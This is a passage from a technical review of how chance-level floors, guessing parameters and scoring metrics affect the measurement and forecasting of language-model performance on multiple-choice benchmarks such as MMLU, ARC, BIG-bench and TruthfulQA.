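Partial knowledge can put a person above or below chance, depending on the wrong options. *Fixing the c Parameter in the Three-Parameter Logistic Model* (Han, 2012) gives an example. The question is how many primes there are below 20, and the right answer is 8. Someone who wrongly counts 1 as a prime arrives at 9. If the options are 7, 8, 9, 18 and "none of above", this person confidently picks 9. If they are 0, 1, 8, 20 and 190, the same person sees that 9 is missing, rules out the absurd numbers and picks 8. Someone who has never heard of primes has a 20% chance of answering either version correctly.

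The correction for guessing doesn't remove this effect. Someone who knows none of the answers but can rule out some options still gets a positive corrected score on average, and Frary calls the name a misnomer. People may also have partial knowledge without realizing it. In two experiments that Frary reviews, people beat chance on questions that they had left blank or thought they knew nothing about. A study with larger samples found only chance-level success on omitted questions, although a reanalysis disputed this result for one phase of the study.

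Samejima (1979), in *A New Family of Models for the Multiple-Choice Item*, pressed the objection against the three-parameter model itself. Exam writers deliberately include plausible wrong options, and it takes some understanding to find them plausible. She therefore divided people into those who solve the question, those whom a wrong option attracts, and those who recognise nothing and guess uniformly. The probability of a right answer is then

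P = P(solves) + P(recognises nothing)/k.

Suppose that at middling ability 10% of people solve a four-option question, 60% fall for a wrong option and 30% guess. Their accuracy is 0.10 + 0.30/4 = 17.5%, which is lower than the 25% expected of people who understand nothing and guess. As ability increases, accuracy on such a question starts at 1/k, dips and then rises. The three-parameter curve can only rise, so fitting it to this pattern is likely to give a value of c below 1/k, as a compromise between the starting level and the dip. Han reports that Lord found many estimates below 1/k and also attributed them to attractive wrong options. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore prefers the name "pseudo-chance level" to "guessing parameter".

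The same caution applies to language models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) suggests that c might reflect habits in choosing answers, prompt conventions, memorisation or learned shortcuts instead of random guessing. In its tests, including c gave consistently better results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On the other benchmarks, leaving c out sometimes gave more accurate ability estimates but often required more questions.

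### What test theorists did about c

Birnbaum anticipated part of the objection. He called know-or-guess a "highly schematized psychological hypothesis" and said the formula could fit the data whether or not the hypothesis was true. On this view, c is just the height at which the curve levels off, and the analyst should estimate it.

Estimating c is often hard because so few exam-takers are near the floor, and the rest of the curve helps little. Han gives an example of two questions, one with a = 0.95, b = −1.10 and c = 0.15, and the other with a = 1.10, b = −0.80 and c = 0.33. With the scaling factor of 1.7, their curves never differ by more than about 1.2 percentage points between abilities of −1 and 1, where most people are, but they differ by 15 points at an ability of −3. An error in c also causes errors in the other parameters. Thissen and Wainer (1985), in *Some Supporting Evidence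 for Lord's Guideline for Estimating "c"*, warn that estimates of c and of difficulty are strongly correlated.

One remedy is to give a single shared value of c to all the questions whose own data cannot determine it. Han argues for a simpler one, fixing c at 1/k for every question. He counts ruling out options as part of solving the problem, so he thinks a and b should account for partial knowledge and c only for completely blind guessing. He compared fixed and estimated values on a school geometry exam, a third-grade English exam and a graduate admissions test, each taken by between 6,000 and 70,000 people. The average estimates of c were 0.251 and 0.260 on the two four-option school exams and 0.198 on the five-option admissions test. Fixing c hardly changed the fit for most questions. The clear exceptions were four questions on the school exams whose estimated c lay between about 0.09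 and 0.16. On those two exams, fixing c also cut the average standard error of b by more than 40%.

The estimates of c for individual questions varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.14. Some of this variation is estimation error, but the four badly fitting questions suggest that some of it is real. The assumption that the floor is 1/k therefore seems much safer for a whole exam than for a single question. It may be less safe for language models, because their errors need not average out as people's do.

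Wright (1995), in *A Critique of 3-PL IRT Estimation*, argued against using a guessing parameter at all. He reasoned that only a few people guess, so a parameter attached to the question is wrong for everyone else who answers it. He preferred the Rasch model, which has parameters only for ability and difficulty, and in which a weak person's lucky correct answers stand out as anomalies. This argument is much less persuasive for a family of small language models, most of which may be at chance on most of the questions.

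Can the answers at least show whether people guess? Maris and Bechger (2009), in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, prove that sometimes they cannot. Set a = 1 for all questions and write t = e^θ. The odds of a right answer are then

P/(1 − P) = (t + c·e^b)/((1 − c)·e^b).

If t is increased by the same small amount for every person, and c·e^b is reduced by that amount for every question while (1 − c)·e^b is kept the same, each person's odds of answering each question correctly do not change. No number of answers can therefore distinguish the two descriptions, even though people are more able and guess less in the second.

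Maris and Bechger imagine two analysts whose exam has fewer very low scores than the Rasch model predicts for normally distributed abilities. One concludes that nobody guessed and the weakest students never took the exam, while the other concludes that those students took it and guessed. Both models fit the data perfectly, so more answers of the same kind would not settle the dispute, but offering an "I don't know" option might.

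Replacing t with u and setting b = 0 and c = 1/4 in this formula gives the odds of (1 + 4u)/3 from the constructed four-option test. In that test, u was a known function of model size, so the analyst could not shift it. But the ambiguity arises whenever researchers infer a model's ability from its answers, as they do with capability scores drawn from many benchmarks.

### Item response theory in scaling laws

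Truong and colleagues infer ability, θ, in this way and then forecast it. They give each question a difficulty z and, in one version, a discrimination d, so the probability of success is σ(d(θ − z)). This formula has no guessing parameter. They found that θ rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so they fit a straight line to the smaller models and extend it. They then forecast the benchmark score by averaging σ(d(θ − z)) over its questions.

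The advantage is that once the difficulties of the questions are known, a few well-chosen questions can be enough to estimate θ for a new model. Truong and colleagues used data from DataDecide, a collection of models trained on 25 different mixtures of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Including snapshots from during training, there were 6,612 models, with results on 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They calibrated the questions using all the answers from models trained on five of the mixtures. They then gave each model from the other 20 mixtures an adaptive test of 50 questions per benchmark. After each answer, they updated their estimate of the model's ability and chose the question that was most informative at that estimate. Each model therefore answered 500 questions instead of 37,682, a reduction of 98.7%. (Their own figure of 99.9% compares the 50 questions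 for one benchmark with the total for all ten.) The calibration takes extra work but only has to be done once.

With right-or-wrong scoring, omitting the guessing parameter c should distort the ability estimates of weak models. If all questions discriminate equally, the most informative question is the one the test-taker is expected to get right half the time. A model that guesses at random among four options is right only a quarter of the time, so its ability estimate falls and the next question is easier. Its chance of success is still 25% on that question, so the estimate tends to keep falling until the easy questions run out.

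The version that Truong and colleagues recommend largely avoids this problem. Instead of marking answers right or wrong, it uses the probability that the model gives to the text of the correct option, adjusted for length. The wrong options don't affect this score, so it need not start at 1/k. It also carries more information than a right-or-wrong score. In simulations with very little noise, two test-takers were enough to recover the questions' difficulties almost perfectly, while right-or-wrong scoring required at least 64.

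The main experiment tested forecasts of which text mixture would produce the most accurate model with 1 billion parameters. Forecasts were scored by decision accuracy, the share of pairs of mixtures that a forecast from smaller models ranks correctly. Guessing would score 50%. The competing two-step method predicts loss from compute and then performance from loss, with a lower limit that the fit can adjust. On ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and MMLU, the recommended version tied with the two-step method when both used the probability of the correct option, and these two beat the rest. The recommended version beat every alternative on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa.

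The method found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the questions being too similar. Question difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge, so no choice of BoolQ questions reveals much about ability. The number of answer options can't be the whole explanation, because PIQA has only two options, like BoolQ and WinoGrande, yet the method did well on it, and HellaSwag has four.

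Since decision accuracy measures only the ranking, these results don't show that one can safely leave out the floor when forecasting a score.

A second experiment is more relevant to models near chance. Truong and colleagues estimated each model's ability from the easier half of a benchmark and used it to predict the scaling curve on the harder half, with small errors. Ability estimated on ARC Easy likewise predicted the curve on ARC Challenge, and abilities estimated separately from the two tests correlated at 0.99. Easy questions can thus distinguish models that all score near chance on hard ones. However, the experiment estimated each model's ability from its own answers, so it did not test whether small models' results predict those of large models. It also needed difficulty estimates for the hard questions, which came from models that had already answered them, and a new benchmark has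 no such answers to draw on.

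## ARC Challenge and BIG-bench: from log-likelihoods to flat curves

The probability that a model gives to the text of the correct option, which Truong and colleagues recommend as a score in its own right, is also the raw material of accuracy. Several steps of arithmetic lie between the two. Schaeffer and colleagues, in the 2024 paper that they later presented at the ICML conference, followed the numbers through each step to find out where the smooth trend disappears. For one question and one model, the steps produce:

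1. the log-probability of the correct option, ln P(correct);
2. its probability, P(correct), which is e raised to that power;
3. its share among the k options, P(correct)/(P(option 1) + … + P(option k));
4. the score, which is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

Accuracy is the average of these scores over all questions. The wrong options first enter the calculation at the share.

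An invented four-option question shows how log-likelihoods can lead to a flat accuracy curve. Each model in the table was trained with ten times the compute of the one above it.

| Model | ln P(correct) | P(correct) | P(likeliest wrong option) | P(each other wrong option) | Share of correct option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.61 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 2 | −3.91 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.22 | 0 |
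| 3 | −3.22 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.53 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.83 | 0.160 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.44 | 1 |

The log-probability of the correct answer rises by 0.69 at every step, which makes it easy to extrapolate. Up to the third model, the log-probabilities of the wrong options rise just as fast, so the correct option's share stays at 0.22. One would expect this from models that are learning how answers in the subject usually read, but not yet which one is right. Only the fifth model gets the question right.

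If the most plausible-sounding option happens to be correct on a quarter of a test's four-option questions, accuracy starts at 25% and stays there as long as the log-likelihoods of all four options rise together. Accuracy rises once the correct options begin to overtake the wrong ones, on one question after another.

### Correlation with compute, question by question

Schaeffer and colleagues evaluated five families of openly available models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The Pythia family provided 64 data points, from eight model sizes between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and eight training snapshots of each. For every question and every family, they correlated the score with training compute, and they repeated this for each quantity in the chain. Their main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the score always rises with compute, around 0 if the two are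 unrelated, and −1 if the score always falls as compute rises.

ARC Challenge is the main illustration. With log-probabilities, about 90% of its questions have a correlation above 0.75, whichever the model family. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities leaves this figure unchanged because the models stay in the same order. Dividing by the total probability of the available options lowers it to about 40%, and turning the resulting shares into right-or-wrong scores lowers it further. The other benchmarks show similar declines. The same ordering of the metrics held in at least 82% to 90% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, depending on the type of correlation.

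Some of the last drop is a by-product of scoring answers as 0 or 1. Suppose that a question changes cleanly from wrong to right at some level of compute and never changes back. With many models, its rank correlation with compute is

√(3q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of models that answer it correctly. This is above 0.75 only if q lies between one quarter and three quarters. A question that only the top tenth of models can answer gets 0.52, even though its scores contain no irregularity at all. The drop from 90% to 40% can't have this cause, because a share can take any value between 0 and 1. It is the more informative result, and it occurs before anyone marks an answer as right or wrong.

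### Probability on the wrong options

In an example from the paper, a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct option of a four-option question. If the three wrong options split the remaining 0.6 evenly, each has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one of them has more than 0.4, the model answers incorrectly, even though the probability of the correct option is the same.

If the correct option has more than half of the total probability across the k options, no wrong option can have more, so the model answers correctly. If its share is below 1/k, at least one wrong option must have a larger share, and the model answers incorrectly. Between these limits, which are 25% and 50% on a four-option test, the result depends on how the rest is split among the wrong options. Models that are just starting to score above chance probably have many of their questions in this range.

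Schaeffer and colleagues explain why such effects need not cancel out, even over a thousand questions. Suppose two models each assign probability 0.4 to the correct option on every question. The first divides the remaining 0.6 evenly among the three wrong options. The second puts all 0.6 on a single wrong option, choosing each of the three equally often. Averaged over the test, every wrong option gets 0.2 from both models, yet the first model scores 100% and the second scores 0%. A forecaster who knows only the average probability on wrong options cannot distinguish them.

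Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options on each question. The correct option's probability gives some guidance, since on several benchmarks the probabilities of correct and wrong options rise together as compute grows. But among questions with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on wrong options varies by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong option of each question, but leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

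Subtracting the chance floor cannot undo any of this, because rescaling accuracy changes neither the order of the models nor the correlation between their scores and compute. Two models that both score 25% on a four-option test both get a rescaled accuracy of 0, even if one of them gives ten times as much probability to the correct answers. The point where the curve leaves the floor and the steepness of its rise depend on when the correct options overtake the wrong ones, and we can't tell from accuracy at the floor how close that is.

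The Brier score is a less drastic way to finish the calculation. It adds up the squared errors of all the shares:

(1 − share of correct option)² + (share of first wrong option)² + (share of second wrong option)² + …

The Brier score is 0 for a model that is certain and right, and 2 for one that is certain and wrong. For the five models in the table it is 0.81, 0.81, 0.81, 0.67 and 0.42. It starts to improve one model earlier than the right-or-wrong score, but it is just as flat over the first three models because it is computed from the shares. On ARC Challenge, Brier scores correlated with compute about as well as the shares did, and much less well than the log-probabilities did.

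### Emergent abilities on BIG-bench

Since 2022, researchers had been arguing about curves that stay flat and then suddenly rise. Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, some multiple-choice and some free-form. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In practice, they looked for scores that stay near random up to some scale and are well above random beyond it. Two of them sorted the BIG-bench tasks by hand and listed 25 that first rose above random with the largest version of GPT-3 or of Google's LaMDA. Others rose only with PaLM, a later and larger Google model.

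Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 scored no better than random even at 175 billion parameters, and the flat curve looked like a fundamental limit. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Yet PaLM, which shared these features, scored above random once it had 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

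On MMLU, Wei and colleagues found that models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, and that models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. These results show that accuracy rises but not that it rises suddenly, because none of the three model families they plotted has a model between those two levels. From the second-largest model to the largest, compute grows by a factor of 14 for GPT-3, 43 for DeepMind's Gopher and 66 for DeepMind's Chinchilla. The constructed four-option curve has no threshold, yet it rises from 34% to 91% over a hundredfold increase in size. It would meet this definition of emergence if tested at widely spaced sizes.

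Wei and colleagues also checked whether their metrics concealed earlier progress by computing the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks, three multiple-choice and three free-form. LaMDA's scores on these tasks were close to random up to about 10²² operations, but the loss was already improving over that range on all six. (One task, a test of logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so a guesser's standard error is about 9 points with two options per question and 7 with five.) Wei and colleagues concluded that the usual metrics can hide improvement, but that this doesn't explain the rise in scores or predict the scale at which it will begin.

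Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric creates the jump. In their mathematical model, loss per token falls as a power law in model size, so the probability p of getting a token right rises smoothly. If an answer has five tokens and all must be right, accuracy is roughly p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like an ability appearing suddenly, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls linearly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Multiple-choice scoring also distorts the trend, because the score on a question jumps from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes the most likely.

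Schaeffer et al. tested whether the jumps came from the choice of metric and the size of the test set. On GPT-3's arithmetic, counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers turned the jump into a gradual improvement. When they generated more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. Among the BIG-bench results that annotators had marked as emergent, more than 92% used one of two metrics: multiple-choice grading or an exact match with the target text. This figure would be stronger evidence alongside the share of all BIG-bench results that use these metrics, since common metrics will account for many of the jumps in any case. Finally, on multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's accuracy jumped, the jumps disappeared when they replaced accuracy with the Brier score.

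### Brier scores and thresholds in loss

That last test is less decisive than it looks, because a Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. Take a model whose shares q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄ have nothing to do with the answer key, on a test where each position is correct a quarter of the time. Its average Brier score is

½ + q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + q₄².

On four-option questions, the average Brier score is 1.5 for a model that puts all its probability on a random option and 0.75 for one that gives every option a quarter. A family of models can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less overconfident, while its accuracy stays at 25%. The average log-probability of the correct option improves in the same way, from −3.46 for a model that puts 0.97 on a random option and 0.01 on each of the others to −1.39 for one that divides its probability evenly.

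Wei and colleagues saw signs of this in LaMDA. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of correct and wrong options rose together, even though the probabilities for each question must add up to 1. They attribute this to larger models giving fewer probabilities close to 0 or 1. Accuracy rose at the scale where the two averages diverged. Some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores may therefore come from reduced overconfidence. On a four-option test, only a Brier score below 0.75 shows that the model's probabilities contain information about the answers.

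Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on MMLU in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same score. Scores improved from the start on eight of the twelve tests, but on MMLU they stayed around 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

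The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer or with the Brier score. The Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but it was still no better than the 0.75 of an even guess. They therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. With f for the rescaled score and η for the threshold,

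f(L) = 0 for L ≥ η, and f(L) rises as L falls below η.

If the loss follows L = E + (N₀/N)^α, the corresponding threshold in model size is N = N₀·(η − E)^(−1/α). Loss can then fall smoothly as models grow while accuracy stays flat at first. The value 2.2 applies only to their tokens and training text, as they point out, so another developer cannot simply adopt it.

Du and colleagues found the same threshold on C-Eval, a Chinese exam with four options, and on English and Chinese versions of GSM8K. The floor on GSM8K is practically zero, so guessing can't explain the flat stretch there. But for GSM8K they report only exact-match scores, the kind of metric blamed in the 2023 reply.

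The answer format may explain part of the threshold on MMLU. In the letter format, Gu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model needed about 400 billion training tokens to rise above chance. Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models, none trained on more than 500 billion tokens, were all near chance on MMLU. But the format cannot be the whole explanation, because RACE has similar prompts and scores on it rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires outside knowledge.

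In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo use a variant of the Brier score that counts only the error in the correct option's share of the probability. Their results for 56 models give some support to each side of the dispute, since the jump remained on MMLU but disappeared on BIG-bench's Persian question-answering task.

Wu and Lo also divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. Below the threshold, scores on the hardest questions first fell with compute and then recovered, while scores on the easiest first rose and then fell. These trends roughly cancelled out, leaving the average flat. One hard question asks how heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option, from cold to hot without external energy, an average probability of 0.18, and gave 0.29 to the option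 that would be right without the "doesn't". Wu and Lo conclude that small models overlook the negation, although another wrong option also got 0.29.

Grouping questions this way may exaggerate the pattern. A question counts as hard if the models below the threshold do badly on it, so any bias these models share, such as a preference for one letter, will make some questions look hard and others easy. As the bias fades in larger models, scores will rise in the hard group and fall in the easy group, even if the questions are equally difficult. One of the easiest questions asks what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. The small models' probabilities for options A to D were 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09, and the correct answer was A.

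Wu and Lo used the two trends to forecast MMLU accuracy, and captured the later rise that a fitted sigmoid had missed. They fitted a separate polynomial to the easy and hard groups, averaged the two and converted the result to accuracy. However, they located the threshold using the full curve and chose the polynomial degrees to suit the shapes they expected. A forecaster with only the flat part of the curve would have to make both choices without seeing the later rise.

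Some of the disagreement is over what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it appears suddenly under right-or-wrong scoring but gradually under a finer metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Whether a metric is continuous has also received more attention than it deserves. For a forecaster, it matters more whether the metric depends on the wrong options. Shares and Brier scores do, and although they are continuous, they can be flat while the log-probability of the correct answer rises.

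### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The DataDecide models, which Truong and colleagues later used for their forecasts, allow a direct comparison of metrics with and without the wrong options. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) ranked the training mixtures by the results of small models and checked which metric best predicted the ranking by accuracy at 1 billion parameters. On five of ten benchmarks, a raw probability was the best predictor at the smallest scales, ahead of accuracy, the correct option's share, and the gap between the correct option and the most likely wrong one.

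The two successful metrics were the probability of the correct option and the total probability of all the options. The second does not require the answer key. A metric that ignores which answer is correct can help to predict accuracy only if the models' early progress is mostly growing familiarity with the kind of text in the options. This fits the first three rows of the invented table, where all four options become more likely together. However, Magnusson and colleagues predicted rankings of training mixtures, and a metric can rank mixtures well without predicting when accuracy will rise above chance.

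Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, found that taking the wrong options into account can even reverse a trend. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and tested them with and without retrieval (adding relevant passages from a text collection to the prompt). Retrieval helped small models more when measured by the probability of the correct answer, but helped large models more when measured by accuracy. The reversal already appeared in the Brier score. On five of six multiple-choice benchmarks, Brier score matched accuracy in whether the benefit grew or shrank with model size and with the amount of training, while the probability of the correct answer matched accuracy on only one. As in the ARC Challenge results, the main change comes from comparing the options, before choosing a winner.

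The problem should be smaller on tests without answer options. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) examines such tests, in which models write out solutions, and compares forecasts based on compute, on model size and data, and on the log-probability of a reference solution. The log-probability law had the most stable parameters, which converged across nearly five orders of magnitude of compute, but it predicted final scores about as accurately as the other two.

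Careful design can strengthen the link between loss and accuracy on multiple-choice tests but does not guarantee one. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes prompts tuned so that loss would predict accuracy. With these prompts, a sigmoid in loss accounted for more than 40% of the variation in accuracy, a fairly modest standard, on 15 of 24 psychological experiments. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in transformed loss in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely change the trend.

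Both sides of the emergence dispute usually plot one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained many models at each size, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

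Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and the chance of success rises from 0.3 at one model size to 0.6 at the next. The average score rises from 27% to 54%, but a researcher who trains one model of each size may plot a jump from 0% to 90% or a drop from 90% to 0%.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split on MMLU. Since training a large model 80 times would cost too much, they took a finished model with 500 million parameters and, 80 times, randomly reset its final layers and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near 0% because they did not produce a valid answer. With 10% MMLU questions, one group of runs scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, all the runs scored around or above 25%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached that level with the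 10% mixture.

Most of this rise is from near 0% up to chance level, as the models learn to give one of the four letters at all. A tester who compares only the probabilities of the letters would never see scores near 0%, because every model would produce a valid answer. The split between runs remained when Zhao and colleagues used the log-probability of the correct answer, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001), so right-or-wrong scoring does not fully explain the split.

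This is evidence that continuous metrics, even those that leave out the wrong options, don't always turn a jump into a smooth curve. It comes from small models and partly reset ones, so it is unclear how often full-scale training runs split this way. When they do, a forecaster has to predict both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run, and one model per size isn't enough to estimate either.

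## Tests whose floor is not 1/k, and models that score below it

A guesser that picks evenly among k options scores 1/k on average when each question has one right answer. Some tests have questions with several right answers, and few real models guess evenly. Some models also do worse on a test as their size increases, and over a range of sizes they score lower than they would by guessing.

### Questions with several right answers

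*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on the work of security analysts. One part has 588 questions, each with up to six options, about reports on hackers and their methods. More than one option can be right, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the right options and no others.

| Right options | Questions | Possible selections of that size |
|---|---|---|
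| 1 | 201 | 6 |
| 2 | 256 | 15 |
| 3 | 113 | 20 |
| 4 | 12 | 15 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |

A guesser has to decide how many options to tick as well as which ones. Deason and colleagues treat every question as having six options and work out two cases. If the guesser draws the number of ticks from 1 to 6 with equal probability, and then ticks that many options at random, it scores

(201/6 + 256/15 + 113/20 + 12/15 + 2/6 + 4/1)/(6 × 588) = 1.74%.

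A guesser that always ticks two options at random can be right only on the 256 of 588 questions with two correct options, and its chance on each of those is 1 in 15. Its expected score is therefore 256/588 × 1/15 = 2.90%.

The paper presents these figures as the range for random guessing, but other ways of guessing at random give scores outside it. Ticking exactly one of the six options at random scores 201/588 × 1/6 = 5.7%. Choosing with equal probability among all 63 possible selections scores 1/63 = 1.6%, regardless of the answer key.

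The choice of floor hardly matters for the models in the study, which scored 43% to 53%. A score of 43% rescales to 0.42 with a floor of 1.74% and to 0.40 with a floor of 5.7%. The choice matters a great deal for small models, because a family whose larger members learn to tick only one option could triple its score without learning anything about security. On a logarithmic axis, this would look like the start of a rise.

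The scoring rule changes the floor too. Deason and colleagues also report a partial-credit score, which divides the number of options that are both ticked and right by the number that are ticked, right or both. A guesser that ticks all six options gets K/6 on a question with K right options. K averages 1.93, so this guesser scores 32% with partial credit and 0.7% without it.

### Uneven answer keys and other baselines

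When some answers are correct more often than others, always giving the most common one scores higher than guessing uniformly. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can name the emotion in short speech recordings. In one part of the test, the words conflict with the tone of voice, as in sarcasm. Uniform guessing would score 10.0% there, and always giving the most common emotion would score 39.0%. The paper reports 16 accuracies for this part, from six models that received the transcript, the recording or both. All 16 are at least three times the uniform-guessing score, but only three (39.1%, 39.1% and 42.6%) exceed 39.0%.

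In another part, the speakers read neutral sentences, so "neutral" is the right answer to every question about the transcript alone. A model that always answers "neutral" would score 100%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 96.6% is no evidence that it can recognise emotions.

A model can also gain or lose from the key without knowing it. Suppose it gives answer i on a share pᵢ of the questions, and i is the right answer to a share qᵢ. If its answers have nothing to do with the questions, it scores

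p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_kq_k

on average. With every pᵢ = 1/k this is 1/k. Chen and colleagues calculate the sum for each model from the answers it gave. On the transcripts of the conflicting recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.8% and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scored 31.0%, but their baselines were 10.0% and 27.5%. With its own baseline as the floor, Gemini's rescaled accuracy is 0.24 and Baichuan's is 0.05. (Statisticians call this rescaling Cohen's kappa.)

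The same sum gives the expected score of a model that prefers one letter. If a model answers C on 70% of a four-option test and each other letter on 10%, and C is right on only 20% of the questions, it scores 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 22%. This is below the 25% chance level, even though no question has misled the model. Such preferences can change with model size, so the floor may differ between points on the same curve. Test makers can prevent this by making every letter right equally often, because the sum is then 1/k for any preference.

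Sometimes the relevant baseline is the score of a test-taker who knows something about the subject but lacks the ability being tested. For ArchitectureIQ, the three-option test about training recipes, Ren and colleagues built 25 pairs of questions with the same recipes but different datasets, chosen so that the winner changes. Anyone who ignores the dataset can get at most one question right in each pair, so this baseline can reach 50%, compared with 33% for chance. Claude Opus 5 picked the same recipe in all 25 pairs and scored 48%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 52%, but it got both questions right in only three pairs, about as many as random guessing would. Rescaled from a floor of one third, these scores become 0.22 and 0.28, but neither is evidence that the model took the dataset into account.

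### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a superstition or misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

The benchmark's main multiple-choice version has 2 to 13 options per question, so its chance level is the average of 1/k over the questions. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its Gopher models, gives this as 22.6%. Dividing 1 by the average number of options would give too low a figure. On a test with equal numbers of 2-option and 13-option questions, for example, guessing scores 28.8%, whereas 1/7.5 is 13.3%.

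Lin and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions by the share of probability a model gave to the true answers. Most models fell below chance, none was significantly above it, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. This is probably because models learn to imitate text, and people often write down misconceptions. To check this, Lin and colleagues turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. Every model family improved with size on these questions, so the form of the questions does not explain why larger models did worse on the originals.

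Part of the decline in truthfulness with model size on TruthfulQA comes from how the questions were chosen. TruthfulQA first discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then added 380 written without testing them on that model. With free-form answers, the four GPT-3 models scored 0.330, 0.309, 0.236 and 0.209 for truthfulness on the whole set, from smallest to largest. On the 380 untested questions they scored 0.378, 0.316, 0.258 and 0.284, so the drop between the two largest models disappears but the earlier decline remains. Scores on the untested questions also fell in GPT-Neo/J, a family not used in the filtering, from 0.384 at 125 million parameters to 0.287 at 6 billion.

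Filtering of this kind can push the floor below 1/k on other tests. ARC Challenge, for instance, includes only science questions that simple programs answered wrongly. Suppose a four-option test contains only questions that one program gets wrong. A model that gives the program's answer on a share m of them, and otherwise picks evenly among the other three options, scores (1 − m)/3. This is 25% if m = 0.25, as expected when a model's guesses are unrelated to the program's answers, but 20% if m = 0.4. Small models that rely on the same word associations as the program will therefore start below chance.

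The decline on TruthfulQA did not last. Lin and colleagues already noted that the largest models in some newer families were improving again. In January 2025, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reported that larger models now did better even without the later training that makes models more truthful.

That update also responded to a different problem, a floor far above chance. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could pick the right option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. One weakness is that several wrong options may paraphrase each other, which makes the right one stand out. The benchmark's creators therefore released a version with two options per question. Nearly all models scored higher on it, which the creators took as a sign that the extra options had not been helping models much.

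But models should score higher with two options anyway, because chance rises from 22.6% to 50%. By the know-or-guess formula, a model that scores 50% on the old version knows 35% of the answers and should score 68% on the new one. If it gained less than 18 points, that would suggest the extra options had helped it. The strong correlation between the two versions is better evidence, although it could also arise if all the models exploited the weakness to a similar degree. The two-option version also still contains clues. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of two-option TruthfulQA, reports that a simple statistical model can separate true answers from false ones using six features of the wording, such as length, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation.

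### The Inverse Scaling Prize

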